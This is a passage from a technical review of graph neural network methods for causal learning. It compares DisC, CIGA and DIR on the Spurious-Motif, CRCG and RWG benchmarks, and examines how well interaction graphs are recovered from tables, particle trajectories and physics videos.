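Fan and colleagues' method, DisC, assumes the opposite, that the shortcut predicts the label and that networks learn it first because it is simpler. It trains one GNN, the shortcut branch, with the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the branch gives to the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each graph's influence on training by p^q. With q = 0.7, a graph with p = 0.95 keeps 96% of its influence, and one with p = 0.10 keeps 20%. The branch therefore mainly learns the easiest pattern, which should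 be the shortcut.

A second GNN, the causal branch, concentrates on the graphs that the first gets wrong. Each graph has the weight

W = L_s / (L_s + L_c)

where L_s and L_c are the ordinary losses of the shortcut and causal branches. If L_c is 1, a graph with the usual pairing and p = 0.95 in the shortcut branch has a weight of about 0.05, and an exception with p = 0.10 has a weight of about 0.70. Later in training, DisC also swaps the shortcut representations between graphs, which weakens the remaining correlation between the two parts.

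Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, take a different route with CIGA, which compares graphs that have the same label. At b = 0.9, two graphs labelled "house" always share a house, but they share a base in only 81.5% of pairs. The part that such graphs have in common is therefore a good candidate for the cause. The first version of CIGA solves

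maximise I(Ĝ; Y), where Ĝ maximises I(Ĝ; G̃ | Y)

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Ĝ is the part the network extracts from a graph, and G̃ is the part it extracts from another graph with the same label. In practice, training pulls together the representations of parts from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes.

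This version requires the size of the causal subgraph to be known, because otherwise the whole graph is a valid answer. The second version, CIGAv2, drops that requirement. It also trains the network so that the leftover part predicts the label as well as possible, but no better than the extracted part. This discourages the network from extracting pieces of the shortcut.

Chen and colleagues assume that the causal part varies no more within a class than the shortcut does. Spurious-Motif satisfies this assumption because each class has only one motif, whereas the bases within a class have an entropy (a measure of variety) of 0.57 bits at b = 0.9. The assumption would fail if a label had many possible causes and one common shortcut. For example, several different chemical groups might make molecules toxic, while most of the toxic molecules in a collection come from a single chemical family.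 The family would then look more like the cause of toxicity than the chemical groups do.

### Conflicting results for the same methods

In Wu and colleagues' own test on Spurious-Motif, DIR scored 39.9% at b = 0.9, against 33.6% for ordinary training. Swapping shortcut parts without the variance term gave 37.1%, so swapping accounted for more than half of the gain.

Other groups did not reproduce DIR's gain. In Chen and colleagues' tests, DIR scored 41.9% against 49.6% for ordinary training at b = 0.9, and 48.7% against 55.5% at b = 0.6. The standard deviation of DIR's scores between runs was 9 to 15 points. On Fan and colleagues' digit graphs, DIR scored about 10%, which is chance, at every strength of the shortcut. They attribute this to DIR's loss function, which doesn't account for how quickly networks learn a strong shortcut, and to its use of a fixed share of edges. A score of 10% on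 graphs with random colours could also mean that DIR hardly trained at all. Its score on the graphs with the usual colours would show whether it did.

The results of ordinary training differ just as much. At b = 0.9, it scored 33.6% in one paper and 49.6% in the other on nominally the same task. This 16-point gap is larger than the advantage Wu and colleagues reported for DIR, so scores from different papers are not comparable, even on a synthetic benchmark.

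CIGAv2 did best in Chen and colleagues' comparison, with 63.4% at b = 0.9. A network trained on randomly shuffled data, in which training and test graphs follow the same distribution, scored 88.7%, so CIGAv2 closed about a third of the gap between ordinary training and this upper reference. ASAP, a pooling method with no causal component that keeps the nodes it rates most important, scored 57.3%, more than the first version of CIGA (51.8%).

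DisC's gains on the digit graphs were much larger. With the usual colour in 95% of training graphs, it raised the graph convolutional network's score from 13.5% to 63.5%. On digits with background colours absent from training, it scored 65.5%, compared with 11.9% for the plain network. On similar graphs made from pictures of clothing, with a weaker shortcut of 80%, the score rose only from 63.6% to 66.9%. DisC scores each edge from the features of its two end nodes, which in these graphs are position and colour. That probably suits pictures in which colour separates the object from its background, and may suit other graphs less well.

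Higher accuracy does not show that a method has found the causal subgraph. Because the true motif is known in Spurious-Motif, Wu and colleagues could check how many of the five edges that DIR ranked highest belonged to it. The share was 26% on balanced data and 19% at b = 0.9. Attention and pooling methods did worse, with 12% to 15% at b = 0.9, but even DIR placed about four of its top five edges outside the motif. Although DIR's accuracy rose, this is weak support for the claim that it predicts from the right edges. Fan and colleagues show more encouraging pictures in which DisC's heaviest edges trace the digit, but they do not report what share of those edges belong to it. Deleting the highest-ranked edges from a trained model's input would test more directly whether the model relies on them.

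### CRCG

Spurious-Motif has only six building blocks. Gao, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Causal Relationships Learning in Graph Neural Networks*, built a more varied test called CRCG (Causal Relationship Configurable Graph). It has 25 types of motif and 25 ways of generating node features. Two motifs can be joined in four ways: by one edge, by several edges, by sharing nodes, or by placing one inside the other.

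The label depends on which of motifs 1 to 5 a graph contains and how they connect. One class consists of graphs with motif 5, for instance, and another of graphs in which motifs 3 and 4 share nodes. There are five classes, so guessing scores 20% if the classes are equally common. Motifs 6 to 10 are the shortcuts, and each has a partner among motifs 1 to 5. When a causal motif is present in a training graph, its partner appears with probability P, and otherwise an unrelated motif takes its place. In the test set the link disappears. (One passage in the appendix puts the link in the test set instead, but the main text and the description of the experiments put it in training, which also fits the results better.)

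Gao and colleagues compared ordinary training with ASAP, DIR, CIGA, DisC and their own earlier method, RCGRL. RCGRL generates instrumental variables, which affect a suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through it, such as a lottery that decides who receives a treatment. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The graphs in the first two columns have no shortcut, and those in the second each have one unrelated motif added.

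| Method | No shortcut | One unrelated motif | P = 5% | P = 20% | P = 40% | P = 80% | P = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.33 | 35.16 | 34.21 | 28.86 | 25.94 | 23.15 | 22.62 |
| ASAP | 48.94 | 33.52 | 31.54 | 26.05 | 23.62 | 22.71 | 22.35 |
| DIR | 46.80 | 36.37 | 38.54 | 32.62 | 27.15 | 24.68 | 20.71 |
| CIGA | 43.18 | 26.42 | 45.16 | 40.48 | 26.06 | 23.05 | 19.76 |
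| RCGRL | 52.72 | 30.50 | 34.94 | 31.96 | 24.83 | 23.51 | 21.26 |
| DisC | 45.60 | 38.35 | 41.25 | 40.00 | 37.00 | 33.50 | 23.60 |

Without a shortcut, only RCGRL clearly beat ordinary training, and CIGA scored 5 points below it. A causal method has to discard part of the graph, which can only lose information when nothing in the graph is misleading. Adding one motif that correlated with nothing lowered ordinary training's score by 13 points. A low score on this benchmark can therefore result from a hard task as well as from a shortcut.

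As P rises, most of the causal methods lose their advantage. CIGA led ordinary training by 11 points at 5% and by less than a point at 40%. DisC kept a lead of about 10 points up to 80%. At 100%, every method scored between 19.8% and 23.6%, and DisC's one-point lead was smaller than the variation between runs of ordinary training.

CIGA's scores look odd at the lower end. With P at 5%, nearly every causal motif comes with an unrelated motif, so the data should closely resemble those in the second column. Ordinary training scored almost the same on both, with 34.2% at 5% and 35.2% in the second column, but CIGA scored 45.2% and 26.4%. A weak shortcut cannot plausibly add 19 points to the score of a method meant to ignore it, so the difference probably comes from training or from details of how the graphs were built. CIGA's 11-point lead over ordinary training at 5% is therefore not good evidence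 that it had found the causal motifs.

Gao and colleagues also varied the shortcut's size and prominence. With P held at 50%, they made the shortcut up to 30 times as large as the causal part. Ordinary training fell from 35.4% to 27.3% and DisC from 41.7% to 36.3%, while CIGA scored below ordinary training throughout. In a separate experiment, they made the shortcut less conspicuous by giving its node features more random variation. ASAP, which has no causal component, beat DIR, CIGA and RCGRL, which all have one, at every level of variation. Gao and colleagues conclude that how often the shortcut accompanies the cause matters more than its size or prominence.

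They also propose an add-on, R-CAM, which compares node representations from correctly and incorrectly classified training graphs. It strengthens the features that recur within a class and weakens those that also appear in graphs the network wrongly assigns to that class. With P at 40%, R-CAM raised CIGA from 26.1% to 36.0% but barely helped ordinary training. With P at 80%, it raised CIGA from 23.1% to 25.9%.

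### When the shortcut is always present

A better method could not fix the collapse at P = 100%. When b = 1 in Spurious-Motif, every house stands on a tree, every cycle on a ladder and every crane on a wheel. A second data set could have the same training graphs and labels, but with the base determining the label and the motif only accompanying it. Any training procedure that uses only these graphs and labels must produce the same network for both data sets.

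In the test set, a third of the graphs have the usual pairing, and the network can label those correctly in both data sets. The other two thirds have an unusual pairing. There the two data sets give different labels to the same graph, so the network can be right in only one of them. Its average accuracy over the two data sets is therefore at most

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

A network that scores 100% when the motif causes the label must score 33% when the base does. This is the same situation as worlds 1 and 2, with subgraphs in place of genes.

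None of the objectives avoids this problem. With DIR, the tree rule and the house rule both have zero error and zero variance. DisC has no exceptions for its causal branch to concentrate on. With CIGA, the motifs and the bases both have zero entropy within a class. A method might still succeed by, say, always choosing the smaller piece, but then the researcher has supplied the answer through that preference. Chen and colleagues note that generalising to new distributions is impossible without assumptions about the environments. For real molecules, researchers often look for the extra information in each molecule's assay or core structure.

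If even 1% of graphs have an unusual pairing, the motif rule is the only one with no errors, and ordinary training on unlimited data would favour it. Gao and colleagues give a theorem that, when a shortcut is present, minimising the training loss cannot recover the causal effect of the graph on the label unless someone can intervene on the shortcut. But the proof assumes that the shortcut still carries information about the label once the causal motifs are known. In CRCG it doesn't, because the motifs determine the label completely, and the proof of a later corollary in the same paper relies on this. Networks probably fail at P = 80% because their data are limited and the shortcut is easier to learn. More data, or more weight on the exceptions, could help. DisC gives the exceptions more weight, which may be why it holds up longest as the correlation rises.

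When labels are noisy, a network can learn the shortcut even from unlimited data. Chen and colleagues distinguish graphs whose causal part fully accounts for the label from graphs whose causal part accounts for it only partly and whose label influences the shortcut. Suppose there are two classes, and the label matches the motif in 75% of graphs and, independently, the base in 90%. The most accurate rule is to follow the base whenever the two disagree, and training on more data only reinforces that rule. If the bases are then assigned at random, that rule scores 50%, while following the motif still scores 75%. Spurious-Motif and CRCG include only the first, easier kind of graph, so success on them is little evidence that a method works when the cause is a weak predictor, as is common in medicine.

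### RWG and the cost of certainty

In 2026 Gao, again as lead author, returned to the question with a stricter theory and a new benchmark. The team objects to merging a whole subgraph into one causal variable and gives a counterexample. Suppose that genes a and b form one block and genes c and d another, and that a drives c while d drives b. Each block then contains a cause of the other, so no single arrow between the blocks, in either direction, describes the system correctly.

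If a third block is entangled with the second in the same way, the first and third blocks can remain correlated even after a researcher controls for every common cause in the merged diagram. This violates the causal Markov assumption that a variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect once its direct causes are known. Most methods for inferring causes from data depend on that assumption.

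The paper's introduction claims that merging "inevitably" breaks the assumptions, but its formal proposition and counterexample show only that this happens "in certain cases". Spurious-Motif seems to avoid this problem because its generator chooses a motif and then a base, so influence runs only from the motif to the base. The result matters more for real graphs, such as gene networks with feedback between modules, where DIR, CIGA, DisC and CAL all work with blocks whose internal relations are unknown.

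Gao and colleagues then ask how many interventions it would take to avoid merging altogether. If each intervention changes one variable, the number is at least

minimum of ⌈(n − r) / 2⌉

where n is the number of variables, including the labels, r is the number of maximal cliques (largest groups of variables that are all linked to one another), and the brackets mean rounding up. The minimum runs over the causal graphs that observation cannot tell apart. A chain X–Z–Y has three variables and two such groups, so the bound is one, and a single experiment on Z does settle both arrows. If an experiment can change k variables at once, the bound is of the order of (n/k) log log k.

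For Citeseer, a standard network of scientific articles and citations, the paper estimates that several thousand interventions are needed. This is near the formula's maximum of 3,312, which is half the 6,624 variables obtained by counting each of the 3,312 articles and its label, before subtracting any cliques. The bound is for establishing every causal relation in the graph, whereas a classifier needs only the causes of the label, which should take fewer experiments. One step of the proof subtracts the variables unrelated to the label, but the next step drops the subtraction without justification. The figure is therefore best not read as the minimum for an accurate classifier.

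A second theorem shows that merging is safe when no block that directly causes the label contains both a cause and an effect of a variable outside the block, and no block mixes direct causes of the label with other variables.

To test this, Gao and colleagues built RWG (Real-World knowledge-based synthesized Graph). One half imitates molecules, using 26 chemical motifs such as the benzene ring and 15 kinds of connector. The other half imitates citation networks, using 25 rules for who cites whom. They compared three ordinary GNNs with DIR and two other networks that have causal components, on RWG and a five-class version of Spurious-Motif.

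They first made the tasks easy enough for the networks to approach 100% accuracy without a shortcut. Adding a shortcut at a strength of 90% lowered accuracy. They then intervened by replacing the shortcut with the same piece in every graph, and accuracy returned almost to its original level.

The recovery is good evidence that the shortcut caused the loss, but it does not show that any method can remove a shortcut unaided. Gao and colleagues knew exactly which nodes and edges formed the shortcut because they had planted them. Once every graph contains the same piece, it carries no information about the label, and the ordinary networks recover along with the causal ones. In a second experiment, they left part of the shortcut unfixed, as if a researcher had mistaken it for part of the cause. Accuracy fell as that part grew, and it fell further on RWG than on Spurious-Motif. The intervention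 therefore works to the extent that the researcher already knows the structure, which DIR, CIGA, DisC and CAL were designed to find.

Networks trained on graphs without shortcuts can still fail when shortcuts appear at test time. Gao and colleagues trained networks on shortcut-free graphs. The networks did well on similar test graphs, but their accuracy dropped sharply when 70% of the test graphs contained shortcut pieces. They could not have learned a spurious correlation in training, yet the unfamiliar pieces still disturbed their predictions. A drop in accuracy on an out-of-distribution test therefore does not prove that a network relied on a shortcut.

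The same paper compares the methods without any help from the experimenters, with shortcut strength set to 70%. On the molecular half of RWG, DIR scored 49.0% and GIN, an ordinary GNN, scored 50.5%. CaNet, which estimates hidden environments and adjusts for them, scored 52.2%. On CRCG, another ordinary GNN, ChebNet, did best with 33.8%, ahead of CaNet (32.8%) and DIR (31.8%).

These rankings are fragile. The RWG test sets have only 200 graphs, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points from sampling alone. ChebNet also trained for 10,000 epochs, while DIR trained for 50. In a separate comparison across shortcut strengths, networks with causal components generally held up better than ordinary ones, but they too lost much of their accuracy at a strength of 90%.

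## Recovering a known interaction graph from tables and particle trajectories

In Spurious-Motif and CRCG, the experimenter knows which part of each graph determines the label. Other researchers have built data in which they know every edge, so they can test the edge claim directly by training a network and comparing the strength it gives each edge with the true graph. They have done this with tables, where the graph links the columns, and with recordings of moving objects, where it links the objects. Networks have mostly failed the test on tables but have often passed it on moving objects.

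### Graphs between the columns of a table

A table of patients might have one row per patient and columns for age, weight and blood pressure. Several GNNs treat each column as a node and learn a weight for every pair of columns while training to predict a target column. Developers often present these weights as a graph of how the measurements interact. They judge the graph by whether it looks sensible, because nobody knows the true graph behind a real table.

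Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning*, scored the weights instead. They generated six ten-column tables, each from a known graph, and picked one column at random as the target.

Three of the tables contain rows drawn from a normal distribution consistent with a random graph. Each of the 45 pairs of columns has an edge with probability 0.267, giving about 12 edges. The other three tables come from structural causal models. In each, ten variables form three layers, and each variable is a smooth nonlinear function of its parents, such as (x₁x₂ + x₃²)/3, plus noise. Three more variables feed the first layer but do not appear in the table.

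Dubbeldam and colleagues tested four neural models. FT-Transformer has no explicit graph but uses attention, in which each column takes a weighted average over all columns, with weights that add up to 1. T2G-Former and FiGNN learn an explicit graph with weights normalised in the same way. For these three, the researchers averaged the weights over the test rows and the model's layers, ignored the weight each column gives itself, and divided each column's weights by the largest of them so that one column could have several strong edges. The fourth model, INCE, stores a list of numbers for each edge, and its developers supply a procedure that turns the list into a strength.

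The score is the ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true edge has a higher weight than a randomly chosen pair without an edge. A perfect model scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. For comparison, the researchers ran BDgraph, a statistical method with no neural network. It assumes Gaussian data and estimates which columns still depend on each other once the other columns are known. In a chain X–Z–Y where neighbours correlate at 0.9, X and Y correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Z accounts for all of that correlation, so BDgraph should leave out the X–Y edge.

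With 1,000 training rows, the scores for edge recovery were:

| Model | Gaussian tables (average) | Causal table 1 | Causal table 2 | Causal table 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| T2G-Former | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| INCE | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| FiGNN | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| BDgraph | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

BDgraph recovered the graph almost perfectly from the Gaussian tables, so 1,000 rows contain enough information to do this. The neural models did no better than chance on the same tables. BDgraph was weaker on the causal tables, whose nonlinear relations it cannot represent, but on average it still beat all four neural models.

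FT-Transformer's 0.75 on one causal table is an apparent exception, but scores on such small graphs vary a lot by chance. If 12 of 45 pairs are true edges, a random ranking scores between about 0.3 and 0.7 in 95% of cases. FT-Transformer's scores also barely changed between 1,000 and 4,000 rows, staying at 0.71 to 0.75 on the first causal table and 0.37 to 0.39 on the second. Its weights therefore seem to reflect something stable that happens to match the true edges in one table but not the other.

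Scores stayed near 0.5 even when Dubbeldam and colleagues increased the data to as many as 100,000 rows. However, they ran this test on only two of the six tables and used default settings.

A model could predict the target well without recovering the edges accurately. On the second causal table with 1,000 rows, FT-Transformer had an R² of 0.84 on the target but an edge score of only 0.38, while BDgraph had an R² of 0.80 and an edge score of 0.83.

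### Restricting the models to the true edges

Dubbeldam and colleagues also trained each model with every false edge blocked. This improved prediction for three of the four models, mainly when data were scarce. The largest gains came on the first causal table, where T2G-Former's R² rose from 0.61 to 0.70 and INCE's from 0.62 to 0.69 with 1,000 rows. With 4,000 rows, both gained less than 0.03. On most of the other tables, the gains were smaller even with 1,000 rows.

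FiGNN did not benefit consistently from the true edges. The other three models give the target its own node, which collects messages from its neighbours, so blocking false edges stops irrelevant columns from sending it messages directly. FiGNN has no target node and predicts by pooling the representations of all the input columns, so every column still contributes. When the researchers rebuilt T2G-Former to pool this way, it also gained less from the true edges.

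The researchers did not run a control with the same number of random edges, so part of the gain may come from having fewer connections. Knowing the true graph also did not guarantee the best score. TabPFN, a model that other researchers pretrained on many artificial tables, received no graph and scored 0.72 on the first causal table with 1,000 rows, above all four models with the true edges.

### Whether the weights are the right thing to score

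One objection to these results is that attention weights may not measure what a model relies on. A column can give another column a large weight but receive a message close to zero from it. After the first layer, each column's representation mixes in information from the others, so a third-layer weight between columns X and Y no longer reflects only those two columns. Averaging the weights over layers can also hide a single layer that has the right edges.

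Dubbeldam and colleagues acknowledge the debate about attention, but say they only expect interacting columns to get higher weights than other pairs. They also found no strong evidence that another way of averaging would change their conclusion. INCE's result supports them, since it also scored near 0.5 and its edge strengths do not come from averaged attention.

A more serious problem is that the models can predict well without learning most of the edges. Suppose the true graph is X–Z–Y and Y is the target. Once Z is known, X adds nothing, so the best prediction of Y uses only Z. A model that gives the X–Z pair no weight loses no accuracy, but is scored as missing an edge. In a table of ten columns, only 9 of the 45 pairs include the target. If the model sees all nine inputs, the best prediction depends only on the target's neighbours, and the other 36 pairs are irrelevant to it.

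FiGNN's graph excludes the target, so it has no weights for the nine pairs that include the target, which matter most. Dubbeldam and colleagues set these weights to zero. This would push FiGNN's score below 0.5 whenever pairs with the target are more likely than other pairs to be true edges, which may explain some of its low scores.

The results are therefore strong evidence against treating these weights as a map of how columns interact, which is how developers often present them, but weaker evidence that the models ignore the columns that matter for the target. Scoring only the nine pairs that include the target would test that better, as would deleting edges and measuring how the predictions change.

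### What a perfect score would show

Even a score of 1 would not show that a model had found causes, because the true graph in this test is undirected. Two columns share an edge if they still depend on each other once all the other columns are known. The chain X→Z→Y and the confounder X←Z→Y therefore both become X–Z–Y, although switching X on changes Y only in the chain.

Some edges in the true graph do not represent an effect in either direction. Suppose X and Z are independent and both increase Y. Among rows with the same Y, a high X tends to go with a low Z, because Z usually has to be higher to produce the same Y when X is low. X and Z therefore depend on each other once Y is known, so Dubbeldam and colleagues add an X–Z edge when they convert their causal graphs into undirected ones, even though changing X would not change Z.

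They also connect variables that share one of the omitted causes, as genes B and C do in world 1, where an unmeasured Z drives both. The test would count an edge between B and C as correct. It measures whether a model finds conditional dependence, which is a reasonable goal for prediction, but researchers who check gene networks against perturbation experiments are looking for causal effects.

### Using a graph that does not matter

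A researcher may also supply a graph that is irrelevant to the task. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested a network on labels that depended only on the sum of the node features, and it did better without edges than with random ones. Their theory explains why training does not remove the influence of the edges.

In a simplified one-layer network that adds up all its node representations, a node's features enter the total once through the node itself and once through each of its neighbours. The output is therefore

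Σᵢ (w₁ + dᵢ w₂) · xᵢ

where xᵢ is the feature vector of node i, dᵢ is its number of neighbours, w₁ is the weight on a node's own features and w₂ is the weight on its neighbours' features. Suppose every node in the training graphs has exactly five neighbours. The network's predictions then depend only on w₁ + 5w₂, and the training data cannot distinguish a network that ignores the edges (w₂ = 0) from one that uses them. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that standard training (gradient descent) settles on w₂ = 5w₁, because that solution has the smallest weights overall.

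The difference appears when nodes have different numbers of neighbours. In a star of 20 nodes, the centre has 19 neighbours and every other node has one, so the centre's features have a weight of (1 + 5 × 19)w₁ = 96w₁ and the others' a weight of 6w₁, although the correct label depends equally on all nodes. A network trained on graphs with five neighbours per node scored 100% on graphs with ten or fifteen neighbours per node, but 75.9% on stars.

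On real data, it is harder to tell whether a graph helps. In the same study, a GNN called GraphConv classified enzymes into six types with 58.2% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for a model that did not use the edges. GraphConv did better than the edge-free model on a dataset of compounds labelled by whether they suppress tumour growth, scoring 76.5% against 72.8%.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues then added edges between nodes with few neighbours, to even out the number of neighbours per node, and marked the new edges as artificial. Accuracy rose for all four architectures on all eleven data sets. The new edges did not represent chemical bonds or social ties, so higher accuracy after adding edges is not evidence that those edges are real.

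### Neural Relational Inference

The picture is different for objects that move and push or pull on one another. Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems*, introduced a model (NRI) that watches objects move and infers which of them interact. Nobody gives it the true edges. It has two parts, which train together:

1. The encoder, a GNN that starts with an edge between every pair of objects, reads their positions and velocities over 49 time steps. For each pair it outputs a probability for each type of edge, such as "spring" and "no spring".
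2. The model draws one edge type for each pair from these probabilities, using a smooth approximation so that training can adjust them.
3. The decoder, a second GNN, predicts each object's next state from the current states and the drawn edges.

The simplest version of the decoder is

xⱼ(t+1) = xⱼ(t) + f( Σᵢ Σₖ zᵢⱼₖ gₖ(xᵢ(t), xⱼ(t)) )

where xⱼ(t) is the state of object j at time t, zᵢⱼₖ is 1 if the edge from i to j is of type k and 0 otherwise, and f and the gₖ are small neural networks. Training reduces the prediction error, plus a penalty that keeps the edge probabilities close to what the researcher expected beforehand.

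The encoder passes messages twice. After one pass, its representation of a pair depends only on the trajectories of those two objects, so it could infer a direct connection between objects that are only indirectly connected. The second pass lets it take the other objects into account.

The decoder could also learn to ignore the edges. If a spring accelerates a ball at 0.3 units, a decoder that ignores the spring and assumes constant velocity misplaces the ball by ½ × 0.3 × t² after time t. After 0.1 time units the error is 0.0015, too small to affect training much, but after 1 unit it is 0.15. Kipf and colleagues therefore train the decoder to predict ten steps ahead using its own earlier predictions.

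They tested the model on three simulated systems. In one, each pair of particles has a spring between them with probability one half. In another, charged particles attract or repel each other with equal probability. The third consists of oscillators that do or do not influence each other's rhythm. Guessing is right 50% of the time. The table gives the percentage of edges each method got right:

| Method | Springs | Charged particles | Oscillators |
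|---|---|---|---|
| 5 objects: correlation between trajectories | 52.4 | 55.8 | 62.8 |
| 5 objects: NRI | 99.9 | 82.1 | 96.0 |
| 5 objects: encoder trained on the true edges | 99.9 | 95.0 | 99.7 |
| 10 objects: correlation between trajectories | 50.4 | 51.4 | 59.3 |
| 10 objects: NRI | 98.4 | 70.8 | 75.7 |
| 10 objects: encoder trained on the true edges | 98.8 | 94.6 | 97.1 |

Correlation was almost useless for identifying springs, while NRI recovered nearly all of them. With ten objects, NRI's accuracy fell by 11 points on charged particles and 20 points on oscillators, but the accuracy of the encoder trained on the true edges barely fell. The trajectories therefore still contained the information needed to recover the edges, but training on prediction alone did not extract all of it.

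The charged-particle results also show that accurate prediction can be weak evidence that the edges are correct. NRI got about 18% of the edges wrong, yet its error one step ahead was only 1% higher than that of a decoder given the true graph. Kipf and colleagues explain that distant particles barely affect each other, so a wrong edge between them adds little error. At twenty steps, NRI's error was 24% higher than the decoder's.

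A model with no graph can even do better on short-range prediction tests. For the oscillators, a recurrent network that read all the trajectories together had about one-fortieth of NRI's error at one step, but a larger error than NRI at twenty.

Kipf and colleagues also applied NRI to recordings of a person walking, where the true graph is unknown. Using the skeleton as the seemingly natural graph predicted movement poorly, and one type of learned edge mostly linked a hand to the other limbs, especially the opposite hand. The hands swing in opposite phase, so the motion of one helps predict the motion of the other. But the walker's gait drives both, so holding one hand still would probably not stop the other, even though the edge implies it would. On basketball data, NRI predicted players' movements about as accurately with inferred edges as with every pair of players connected.

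### What trajectories supply that a table lacks

*GraIP* (2026), a benchmarking framework, places NRI and methods that learn causal graphs in the same scheme, in which one component proposes a graph and another makes predictions from it. Much of the difference between NRI and the causal methods comes from the data.

Time order helps identify the direction of an interaction. If gene B in world 2 is a fresh coin toss at every moment and gene C copies B's previous value with probability 0.82, then each value of B agrees with the next value of C 82% of the time. Each value of C agrees with the next value of B only 50% of the time. Since effects do not come before their causes, C cannot be driving B. A static table that paired each value of B with the value of C it influenced would also show 82% agreement, but it would not reveal the direction.

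Time order does not rule out a hidden cause. If B copies an unmeasured variable Z immediately and C copies it one moment later, each with probability 0.9, the records could look exactly the same as if B caused C.

Random starting states can settle that question, just as switching B at random distinguishes world 1 from world 2. A simulator places each particle at random, independently of everything else, which amounts to an intervention on the starting state. Later positions are not randomized, because forces have acted on the particles. But in the spring and charge simulations, the edges and the recorded particles' positions and velocities determine what happens next, so there is no hidden cause.

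NRI also has to predict the future of every object, so every edge with a noticeable force affects its training error. A model that predicts one column of a table can ignore most of the edges. The 50,000 training simulations have different graphs but the same force law, so the decoder cannot store one fixed graph in its weights, as a model trained on a single table can. It needs the encoder to infer the edges of each new system.

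Neither time-ordered data nor data from varied graphs is necessary or sufficient for recovering an interaction graph. *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026) tested methods on simulated systems in which all trajectories share one graph. MTGNN, a forecasting GNN that learns a graph only to improve its predictions, recovered edges at a rate close to chance despite having time-ordered data. AIDD, which is designed to infer the graph, recovered it almost perfectly for springs. *GINA* (2021) infers graphs from snapshots with no time order, using the patterns that interactions leave among neighbouring nodes. Its developers consider the main remaining challenge to be graphs in which the type of interaction differs greatly from edge to edge.

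### Changing the system

A model that recovers the right edges may still be unable to predict what happens when someone changes the system. *CoPhy* (Baradel, Neverova and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark that tests this ability with simulated towers of blocks, bouncing balls and colliding objects. A model sees one complete run, then has to predict how the run would unfold if an object in the starting scene were moved or removed. Hidden properties, such as each object's mass and friction, stay the same in both runs. This is a layer 3 question in the causal hierarchy because it asks what would have happened to the same system under a different start.

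In every CoPhy setup, at least two combinations of the hidden properties lead to clearly different outcomes, so the starting scene alone is not enough to predict the result. The survey *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) notes that CoPhy requires a precise estimate of the final state, whereas some similar benchmarks use multiple-choice questions.

Baradel and colleagues' model, CoPhyNet, uses a GNN to follow the objects through the first run and summarises each object's behaviour as a list of numbers. A second GNN predicts the changed run from the new starting scene and these summaries. On collisions, CoPhyNet's mean squared error was 0.173, compared with 0.701 for an interaction network, an earlier GNN that was given only the new starting scene. On scenes with four balls, CoPhyNet's error was 1.98 and the interaction network's was 4.79.

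The comparison with the interaction network mostly shows how much it helps to see the first run. Copying the outcome of that run gave errors of 0.665 on collisions and 2.69 on balls, both lower than the interaction network's. A fairer comparison uses similar models with and without an estimate of the hidden properties. On towers of four blocks, the error was 0.552 without the estimate, 0.478 with it, and 0.410 when the model received the true properties, so the estimate closed about half of the gap.

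A simple classifier could correctly predict both an object's hidden mass and friction from CoPhyNet's summaries in 66% to 69% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. The graph helped mainly when the number of objects differed from training. Replacing the GNN with an ordinary network made little difference when training and test towers both had three blocks, but raised the error from 0.478 to 0.764 when the test towers had four.

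CoPhy thus tests the intervention claim, but its training data include the outcomes of changed runs, so success doesn't show that a model can learn the effects of interventions from observation alone. The benchmark also doesn't test the edge claim, because CoPhyNet's graph connects every pair of objects.

*Causal Discovery in Physical Systems from Videos* (Li, Torralba and colleagues, 2020) uses simulated videos of five balls in which each pair is connected by an invisible rigid rod, an invisible spring or nothing, with equal probability. The model, V-CDN, first learns to track points on the moving objects without labels. It then infers the type of link between each pair and a number such as the spring's length, and uses both to predict the movement. It identified links more accurately as it saw more frames. Without retraining, the parts that infer links and predict movement also worked on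 scenes with three, four, six or seven balls.

For the intervention test, Li and colleagues changed an inferred link inside the model, made the same change in the simulator, and compared the results 30 steps later. The model could predict the effects of these changes, even for link parameters outside its training range. This is stronger evidence than a good edge score because it tests whether altering an edge has the right effect. However, the test requires the simulator's true values, which the researchers used to fit a conversion from the model's unitless internal numbers to the simulator's parameters.

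Li and colleagues describe their varied scenes as data from unknown interventions. That is fair for a simulator that picks the links at random, but natural scenes may differ in many other ways at once. They also assume that no object affects another within a single time step, which is only approximately true of objects joined by a rigid rod. For videos of shirts, trousers and towels, the true links are unknown, so they could only show that the inferred graphs looked plausible.

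A successor, *FORCE* (2026), edits inferred relations between objects in video without converting them to simulator values. It makes the forces between two objects equal and opposite, which suits physics but would not suit genes, because one gene can regulate another without any effect in return. The study covers only graphs with few edges, because the difficulty of recovering a graph depends on how many neighbours each node has. It also measures how errors in the objects' estimated positions affect the results.

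### Larger systems and hidden objects

Most of these successes involve a handful of objects, all of them visible. In the 2026 comparison that included MTGNN, several methods that did well with 10 nodes did much worse with 100. The comparison used the area under the precision–recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1 and suits graphs with few true edges better than the ROC AUC does. With 100 nodes, AIDD scored 0.18 and 0.01 on two kinds of graph in one of the four simulated systems, and SCOTCH scored between 0.02 and 0.37 across the systems.

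Hidden objects are another difficulty, because two visible particles attached by springs to the same hidden one could appear to interact, as genes B and C do in world 1. *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents* (2026) points out that earlier methods generally assume that every interacting object appears in the data, and it tries to reconstruct the missing trajectories along with the edges.

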